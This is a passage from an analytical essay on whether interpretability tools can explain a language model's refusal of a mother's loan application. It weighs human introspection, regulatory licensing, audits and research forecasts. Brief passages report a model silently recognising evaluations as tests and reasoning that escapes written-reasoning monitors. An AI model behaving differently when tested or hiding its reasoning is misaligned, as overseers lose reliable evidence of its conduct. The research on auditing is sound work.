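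Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complain in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that nobody had built a research programme on Nisbett and Wilson's work despite its fame, and they offer their own experiments on "choice blindness" as a remedy. In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

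Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Including swaps they reported later, they detected no more than 26%. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those explanations and the ones participants gave for their real choices. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as mentioning a smile when the face in their hand was solemn.

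The lead researcher, Petter Johansson, told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. A more serious limitation is that participants were explaining choices they had not made. They might have explained their real choices correctly, although a listener could hardly have told the two kinds of explanation apart. An officer with a written guideline and a file also has much more to go on than someone comparing two strangers' faces.

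None of these experiments tested loan officers or compared people with language models. They make it plausible that an officer's stated reasons are no more reliable than a model's, particularly where prejudice is involved, but they do not establish it.

### Reasons to ask more of a model

Courts also trust people's explanations of their own decisions less than the double-standard argument implies. In a discrimination case, a court can reject a loan officer's explanation as a pretext and look at how the lender treated similar applicants. EU law can even require the lender to prove that it did not discriminate.

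Defenders of a double standard add that an intentional explanation, one given in terms of beliefs and decisions, can leave out the fault that needs fixing. Before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, a faulty sensor had sent the aircraft's stability software a wrong reading. One could say that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That explains the dive, but not why the design was faulty: the software relied too heavily on one sensor. Investigators needed the design-level explanation to prevent another crash. By the same reasoning, a developer might need to know why its model penalises maternity leave in order to repair the model, but Ms A. needs to know only that it penalises maternity leave.

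The same defenders point out that some of a network's internal features may not correspond to anything we could call a belief or a reason. A sentence such as "The model thought your income was unstable" would then be an approximation that nobody could check against the model's real "reasons". This is a good argument against such sentences, but it has less force against a statement that lower repayments reduce the refusal rate, which the lender can test without attributing thoughts to the model.

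Accountability is a more important difference. Ms A.'s representative could ask an officer whether she would also have refused someone who had taken a sabbatical. The lender could discipline the officer if she had broken its rules. If the officer said that 42% was too high and then approved the next applicant at 42%, Ms A. could use the inconsistency against her.

Zerilli and colleagues reply that sanctions exist because people have motives that can lead them astray, and a machine has no motives to correct. But sanctions also determine who bears the loss from a wrong decision, which a lender can do and a model cannot. The lender can adopt a reason as its own, apply it to the next applicant and pay damages if it is false. Ms A.'s lender could not honestly commit to the 40% guideline while using this model, because the model approves her unchanged file 38 times in 100.

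People may also be better at judging whether an officer's reason is plausible than whether a model's is, because they share the officer's psychology. The evidence for this is mixed. Young (2022) reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, plausible reasons were often false. Shared psychology may still help a lawyer know which questions to ask. Most people can imagine an officer's prejudice against mothers, but few would guess that a paragraph from a company's careers page could make a model's hiring decisions more biased.

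Scale also matters. If three officers at different banks each had a 62% chance of refusing Ms A., and decided independently, all three would refuse her 24% of the time. If the three banks used the same model and prompt and each followed the majority of 100 runs, all three would refuse her about 97% of the time. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court also affects a whole country, and that higher stakes call for stricter standards whether a person or a model decides. That seems right, but it still supports stricter checks on a widely used model. An auditor could carry out those checks across many applications without requiring each refusal letter to explain the model's mechanism.

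Finally, a model is easier to investigate than a human officer. The lender can run Ms A.'s file 1,000 times with one fact changed, but it cannot make an officer forget the file and decide again. The developer can also suppress a feature inside the model. Science does not allow a similar test inside an officer's head, and her privacy would count against it if it did. Zerilli and colleagues accept that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at reasonable cost. Because more is feasible with a model, this principle can require more transparency from it. For now, that means repeated runs for most lenders, and internal analysis only where the developer can provide it at reasonable cost.

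Treating people and models equally could also mean raising the standard for people. In *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), Batson, an Anthropic researcher, says he would like judges' rulings to seem at least as reasonable to the parties as an AI system's would. He is talking about the quality of written opinions, and he notes that an explanation can make sense to people without being causally correct. A lender that wanted true reasons from its officers could give them matched files, as it does with the model.

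### Licensing what nobody fully understands

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) uses the comparison with people to propose a way of regulating AI. The paper values mechanistic evidence but objects to making it the deciding condition for using a system. A hospital lets a surgeon operate because of her training and examinations, without needing a theory of her cognition. It monitors her results and can withdraw her permission, and patients can sue her for malpractice.

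The proposal, called calibrated verification, would authorise an AI system for a specific use if six things were in place: a defined area of use, independent checks, monitoring after release, someone accountable, a way for affected people to contest decisions, and a procedure for withdrawing the authorisation. The proposal makes approval this specific because a model that is good at one task may be bad at a similar one. It cites an experiment in which consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex task were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than consultants without it.

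Each requirement scores 1 if it is present and adequately documented and 0 if it is not. The overall result is the lowest score:

VC_min = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A lender that met every requirement except monitoring would average 0.83, but its result would be 0 and it could not use the system. Strong interpretability evidence could not make up for the missing monitoring.

Konrad and colleagues also rate existing systems of regulation, though they call the ratings illustrative. They rate American credit law high for accountability and for letting people contest decisions, but low for monitoring, because the public usually cannot see whether a lender's model is getting worse. The high rating for contesting decisions seems generous, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a refused applicant no general right to have the decision reconsidered.

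In medicine, such supervision can be far from complete. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that the documents for only 62 included a prospective study for monitoring the device after release. It is reasonable to trust a surgeon because of institutions that took a long time to build, and comparing an AI system to a surgeon does not place the system under those institutions.

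Konrad and colleagues argue against relying on mechanistic evidence partly by citing a gap of 53 percentage points that Basu and colleagues reported in 2026 from a single clinical setting. Konrad and colleagues describe it as the gap between detecting information about a hazard in the model's internal representations and the model's output behaviour. A gap of this size would arise, for example, if researchers could read the hazard from the activations in 90 cases out of 100 but the model's answers reflected it in only 37. Elsewhere they describe it as the gap between detecting the hazard and correcting the output, which is different because it concerns whether researchers could repair the model.

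The figure suggests that a model can represent a fact without acting on it, as the model that refused Ms A. may have done with her maternity leave. The figure does not, on either description, measure how well interpretability explains a decision a model has already made.

### One refusal by an authorised system

If the lender's system had passed all six tests, Ms A. would know that someone had checked it on loans like hers and could withdraw it if it failed, but she would still not know why it refused her. A system can be accurate and fair on average and still be wrong about one applicant, just as a licensed surgeon can make a mistake. An injured patient can ask what happened in her own operation, even if the surgeon was qualified.

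Konrad and colleagues do not deny this. They define contestability as whether affected people can "obtain reasons and appeal". Their proposal, calibrated verification, therefore still requires the lender to find a reason for each refusal, but does not provide a method for doing so. The monitoring could help Ms A. indirectly, by showing how often the system refuses applicants who have taken maternity leave or how often appeals succeed.

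The lender could also have an officer review Ms A.'s file and make a new decision. If the officer refused Ms A. because 42% is above the limit, and signed a letter saying so, Ms A. would have a reason that a named person was prepared to defend. The officer might be wrong about her own motives, but Ms A. could ask whether the lender had approved anyone else at 42%. This works only if the officer makes the decision herself. If she just signs what the model returned, she is giving a reason for a decision she did not make, much like the people who explained why they had chosen faces they had actually rejected.

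If the lender keeps the model's decision, it must test whether the reason it gives actually affects the refusal rate, and answer for that reason as it would for an officer's. The comparison with human decision-makers shows that Ms A. does not generally need a description of the model's circuits, any more than she would need one of an officer's neurons. The lender must still give her a reason it is willing to be held to. Because it can re-run the model, it has less excuse for a false reason than it would if an officer had decided.

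## Whether better tools would close the gap

Suppose some years from now an expert could give a complete and verified account of the run in which the model refused Ms A. Every feature is correctly labelled, attention is covered, no error nodes remain, and every intervention on the original model has the predicted effect.

Such an account would be about her case and describe the computation accurately. To cover the whole process, the lender would have to add its guideline, prompt and random draw. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that studying models one at a time may not be enough when several work together, because the result can depend on how they interact.

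The account would contain the main factors but would not show which ones they were. The expert could use it to calculate the effect of any change to the file, but would still have to choose whether to compare Ms A. with an applicant at the limit, with the average applicant or with herself without the leave. Ms A. could not read the account, and sending it to her would not meet the lender's duty. Her lawyer would have excellent evidence of which factors the model had used, but not of whether the law allowed their use. The lender might also miss its deadline if the developer, which alone holds the weights, declined to run the tool.

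A perfect tool would thus meet two of the six conditions by ensuring that the statement is about this case and is true. It would help with naming the main factors and contesting the decision, but it would not make the statement readable or deliver it on time.

### The forecasts and where they stand

Much better tools may be coming. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, able to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He also said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

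The scan he describes would check a model for tendencies to lie or seek power, for weaknesses that let users get round its safeguards, and for cognitive strengths. It might reveal that a model penalises career breaks, but not whether that tendency decided Ms A.'s application. In the same essay, Amodei argues against making such scans compulsory yet, partly because it is unclear what a law should require of companies. Credit law already specifies what lenders must give an applicant, and a scan would not meet that requirement.

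Anthropic's later commitments were narrower. In February 2026, as part of a wider goal due by 1 October, the company undertook to use interpretability to assess new models in a way that added to behavioural tests. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company had high confidence in the rest of these plans but only "moderate confidence" in the interpretability parts, and warned that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than releasing the model. On 19 October, Anthropic reported in an update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, included evidence from interpretability. But it retired the goal "in its current form" while it considers which alignment goals are most effective. None of the roadmap's remaining goals is about interpretability.

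Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year it too has shifted, towards work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. This does not refute Amodei's forecast, which has years to run. But a team with full access to a frontier model is no longer mainly trying to produce the kind of complete account imagined for Ms A.

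Some of the team's new work is closer to Ms A.'s question than its earlier work. The team investigates incidents in which Claude misbehaved, and Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on identifying which contextual factors drove the model's decisions. Ms A. wants to know the same about the decision on her file. However, a developer can assign researchers to a handful of serious incidents, while a lender may have 1,000 refusals a month to explain.

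### Automating the work

AI systems could make up that difference in numbers. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, researchers had found at most about 3% of them. AI systems already label the features, and Anthropic is working on automating the search for circuits. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers, in fields including AI, as soon as early 2027.

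If that happened in interpretability, explaining a refusal would take far less time. A person using the method of Lindsey and colleagues would need 3,000 to 6,000 hours to trace 2,000 words of reasoning. An AI agent working 60 times as fast would need 50 to 100 hours, and 100 such agents working in parallel could finish within an hour.

They could also finish within an hour and be wrong. A court would have to rely on one AI system's explanation of another, and language models that describe activations often add plausible details of their own. Researchers can test for this by planting a known flaw in a model and checking whether the explanation identifies it. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model and several other teams worked out what it was, some of them using interpretability tools. Researchers could run the same exercise with a planted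 bias against career breaks.

Better tools have already found information that was missing from models' output. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 with natural-language autoencoders, the descriptions they produced suggested that in 10 of 16 evaluations the model recognised more than 5% of cases as tests. In most of these evaluations, its output almost never mentioned this, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Ms A. has reason to fear that the model in her case also registers a fact that its output omits, although a model can register a fact without using it.

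The networks may also be easier to read than researchers thought. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who had long been pessimistic about detailed understanding, argued that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives his example of an image-recognition neuron that responds to both cars and cats because both contain a V shape. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes his estimate, from preliminary audits of a current language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neurons have one main function when their positive and negative activity are counted separately. If that holds up, an expert could read Ms A.'s refusal from the model's own neurons, without a transcoder and its errors.

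Other specialists were less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says the field can explain under 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models, and that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the post is little more than a hunch. Mowshowitz considers the work important but in some ways overstated. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* cites a remark by Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

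The field has also been through a similar cycle before. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how the excitement of 2023 over SAEs had turned to confusion by 2024 and 2025, when methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones. Even if Cammarata is right about the neurons, the expert could not tell from correct labels alone how thousands of them combined to favour "refuse".

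### Whether there is an explanation to extract

All these hopes depend on the model containing something that people could understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that it does. A model that handles new cases well must have picked up regularities in its training data, and these regularities allow the data to be described more briefly. For example, someone who has the equation and starting conditions of a pendulum doesn't need to store its every position. On this view, the network's computation is already an explanation of its output, and the researcher's job is to extract it. To be faithful, an extracted explanation must match the model's intermediate steps as well as its output.

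This gives researchers a target. If one expert claims that the model linked the gap to lost pay and so refused, and another claims that it linked the gap to future children and so refused, at least one of them should be wrong. But many interpretations fitted the small networks of Méloux and colleagues equally well, which is evidence against this view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept in their paper that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

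They also state that the field depends on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism, for which they offer no argument. Its strong form claims that people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of such a model, and its weak form claims that they can understand most of it. The conjecture fails if models rely heavily on concepts that nobody could translate into human terms.

Even the strong form would not be enough for Ms A. It allows the person trying to understand the model enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools, but Ms A gets only a letter.

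### Causes and justifications

The complete account could show that the employment gap added 0.6 to the score for "refuse" because the model treated it as a sign of lost pay, but not whether the gap should have counted. That depends on whether past gaps predict missed payments, whether a lender that knows Ms A.'s current income needs to consider them, and what the law permits.

For example, the CFPB's removal of the effects test from Regulation B took effect in July 2026. The regulation then stopped prohibiting neutral criteria on the ground that they disadvantaged women more than men, although a model that applied such a criterion performed the same computation before and after the change.

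The strongest reply is that a lender cannot properly justify a decision without knowing its cause. It can defend the refusal by citing the 40% guideline only if the debt led to the refusal, and a complete account would expose a justification invented afterwards. The account might also show that the model inferred lost pay from the gap and missed payments from lost pay, so the lender would know which assumption to check against its records of past loans. But the lender would then be studying borrowers rather than the model, and even a strong correlation would not make it lawful to count maternity.

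In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. To do this, they need to know the institution's rules, why it has them and how they led to the decision. Ms A. can't learn any of this from a list of features unless the features amount to a rule that the lender is prepared to take responsibility for.

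For self-advocacy, bare causal facts are more useful in making a complaint than in planning a new application. If Ms A. learns that her chance of refusal falls from 62% to 55% when "unpaid leave" appears in her file, she knows what to complain about without knowing any rule. But without a rule, she cannot tell how the lender will treat a file that differs in other ways.

David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl make a different demand in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023). They argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration, which concern both what they find out and how they act on it. If so, the lender may have wronged Ms A. when it adopted the model's decision without knowing its basis. Even a perfect explanation six months later would document that wrong without undoing it.

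If tests had shown that the model predicts repayment better than the lender's loan officers do, the lender could claim to have taken applicants more seriously than an officer who skims the file. This argument has some force, but the test results are about applicants in general, and the lender owes consideration to this particular applicant. Better tools would help it fulfil that duty only if it used them before refusing her.

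### Whether a short true account exists

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that better tools could ever deliver what people want from them. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a text that short could capture the model's behaviour, the model would not need to be so large. A short explanation also leaves out the edge cases, which much of the model's complexity exists to handle. Ms A. is an edge case because she was 50 euros over the limit and received 38 approvals in 100 runs.

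In her case, "refuse" might lead "approve" by 0.49, with 1,525 features each adding 0.01 to the lead and 1,476 each subtracting 0.01. This list of 3,001 features would be complete, but removing any one of them would change the refusal rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A letter that named two or three of them as the main ones would be false.

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability can reply that a statement of reasons has to explain only one decision, so the size of the whole model is the wrong comparison. In the Dallas example, Arora and colleagues could change the model's answer using groups totaling just 23 neurons.

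A better reply is that thousands of small contributions may all depend on one fact. If most of the 1,525 features weaken when the lender lowers the repayments in the file to 1,000 euros, the lender can still tell her how much the lower repayments would have improved her chances. That statement is short and true, even if the mechanism has no short description. The argument therefore weakens the case for mechanistic explanations more than the case for statements of reasons. It weakens both only if the verdict also depends a little on everything in the file, including the layout, the order of the documents and the tone of the employer's letter. The lender would then have no main factors to name, however good its tools were.

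Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the field's record, describing its returns as "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers had identified components involved in one task, but these performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. This criticism is much less convincing for safety assessments now that Anthropic includes interpretability evidence in its system cards. It is more convincing for single decisions, since the graphs of Lindsey and colleagues still failed on most prompts.

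They recommend starting instead from patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule. Karvonen and Marks did roughly this when they removed directions for race and sex from models that screened job applicants. Work at that level could support a discrimination claim even if nobody described the mechanism.

### From an effect to a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that better tools alone would not correct a weakness in how researchers reason from their results. Showing that a component affects behaviour does not show what the component does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The immediate disruption occurs because other regions depend on the silenced one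 and are disturbed by its sudden loss. In language models, disabling a component can instead understate its role. When researchers disable some attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

This could easily mislead Ms A.'s expert. For example, suppressing either "maternity leave" or "part-time work" alone might leave the refusal rate at 62%, because each feature makes up for the loss of the other, while suppressing both lowers it to 50%. An expert who tested the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the refusals.

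Hu and colleagues propose five principles for avoiding such mistakes. One is to state what operation a component performs and derive predictions that could fail. For example, the "maternity leave" component might stand for lost pay or for future children. If the file also states that the employer paid Ms A. her full salary throughout, suppressing the component should make no difference if it stands for lost pay, but should still lower the refusal rate if it stands for future children.

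A lawyer might point out that courts accept less evidence than scientists do, and for most statements of reasons that is enough. To say that the leave counted against Ms A., the lender needs to know only that changing the leave changes the refusal rate. The stricter scientific standard becomes necessary when the legal question is how the leave led to the refusal, as it is under the American rule against assuming that applicants will have children and lose income. Hu and colleagues expect interpretability researchers to be able to make progress as neuroscientists did, by breaking broad questions into more precise ones.

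### Narrower questions and expert readers

Researchers can set a more modest goal instead of waiting for a complete account or giving up on one. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now works directly on problems that suit its skills and matter for making the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, and it measures its progress by experiment. Anthropic's team described its own change of priorities a year later.

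Both teams work on safety, but their approach would also apply to loans. A pragmatic researcher would choose a single question, such as whether the leave raised the refusal rate through lost pay, and drop any tool that did not answer it better than re-running the model on the file with changed text. The researcher might drop activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and SAEs, since none improved predictions in the test by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues.

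Interpretability results could also go to someone other than the applicant. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes using them as evidence for auditors, certification bodies, insurers and corporate buyers, with each party's access depending on its role. Developers would design models for inspection and keep unalterable records linking each decision to the circuits behind it. Auditors could then repeat standard interventions on every new version.

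An audit of the model would avoid two of the obstacles. An expert, rather than Ms A., would have to understand the evidence, and the auditor could finish before the lender refused anyone, so the one-month deadline would not apply. A single audit could also cover all the lender's refusals. But it would not explain why the model refused Ms A. in particular. If an auditor found that suppressing a maternity feature lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points across 500 files, the lender could not give that as the reason for refusing her. A European court might still accept the finding, together with a paired test on her own file, as grounds for presuming discrimination.

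Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling explanation of a model gives the auditor false confidence but fails under scrutiny. They concede that mechanistic methods are labour-intensive and do not yet scale to frontier models, and their paper argues for mechanistic audits without trying one. A regulator could reduce the danger of false confidence by testing auditors first. It might give them ten models, five of which it had trained to penalise career breaks, and ask them to identify those five. An auditor guessing at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of naming all five correctly.

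### What would count as progress

Researchers can work on the engineering obstacles, but removing the institutional ones requires a contract, a regulator or a legislature. The conceptual obstacles would remain even with perfect tools and full access, because they concern what an explanation is for and whether the facts allow one. The thresholds in the table are only suggestions.

| Obstacle | Kind | Result that would show progress |
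|---|---|---|
| Part of the computation stays unexplained | Engineering | Experts find the planted cause of 95 out of 100 test refusals and name few false causes |
| Long reasoning takes too long to trace | Engineering | A tool traces a 2,000-word run within a day, at a price a lender would pay for one refusal |
| Components make up for one another | Engineering | Experts correctly predict the refusal rate before they suppress several features at once |
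| Experts give different accounts of one run | Engineering, perhaps conceptual | Two teams working separately name the same factors |
| Only the developer holds the weights | Institutional | An outside expert examines one customer's refusal within a month |
| Records or old models disappear | Institutional | An expert reconstructs a refusal two years later |
| Courts have no agreed standard for such evidence | Institutional | A court rules on an intervention result after hearing experts from both sides |
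| A cause is not a justification | Conceptual | A regulator lists the factors that may count, and lenders reverse refusals that rested on others |
| An explanation comes too late to be consideration | Conceptual | Lenders check what a verdict rests on before they adopt it |
| There may be no short true account | Conceptual | Readers of a one-page statement correctly predict how the model treats altered files |

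A lender could test now, without access to the model's weights, whether short and true explanations of its refusals are possible. It could take 200 refusals, write the best short statement of reasons that repeated runs support for each, and ask readers to predict from the statement whether specific changes to the applicant's file would raise or lower the refusal rate. If readers predicted well, the lack of a short mechanistic account would matter much less to applicants. If they predicted badly even with the best statements, lenders using such models could not meet a duty to name the main factors. Legislators would then have to accept statements of reasons that omit the main factors or keep the models out of these decisions.
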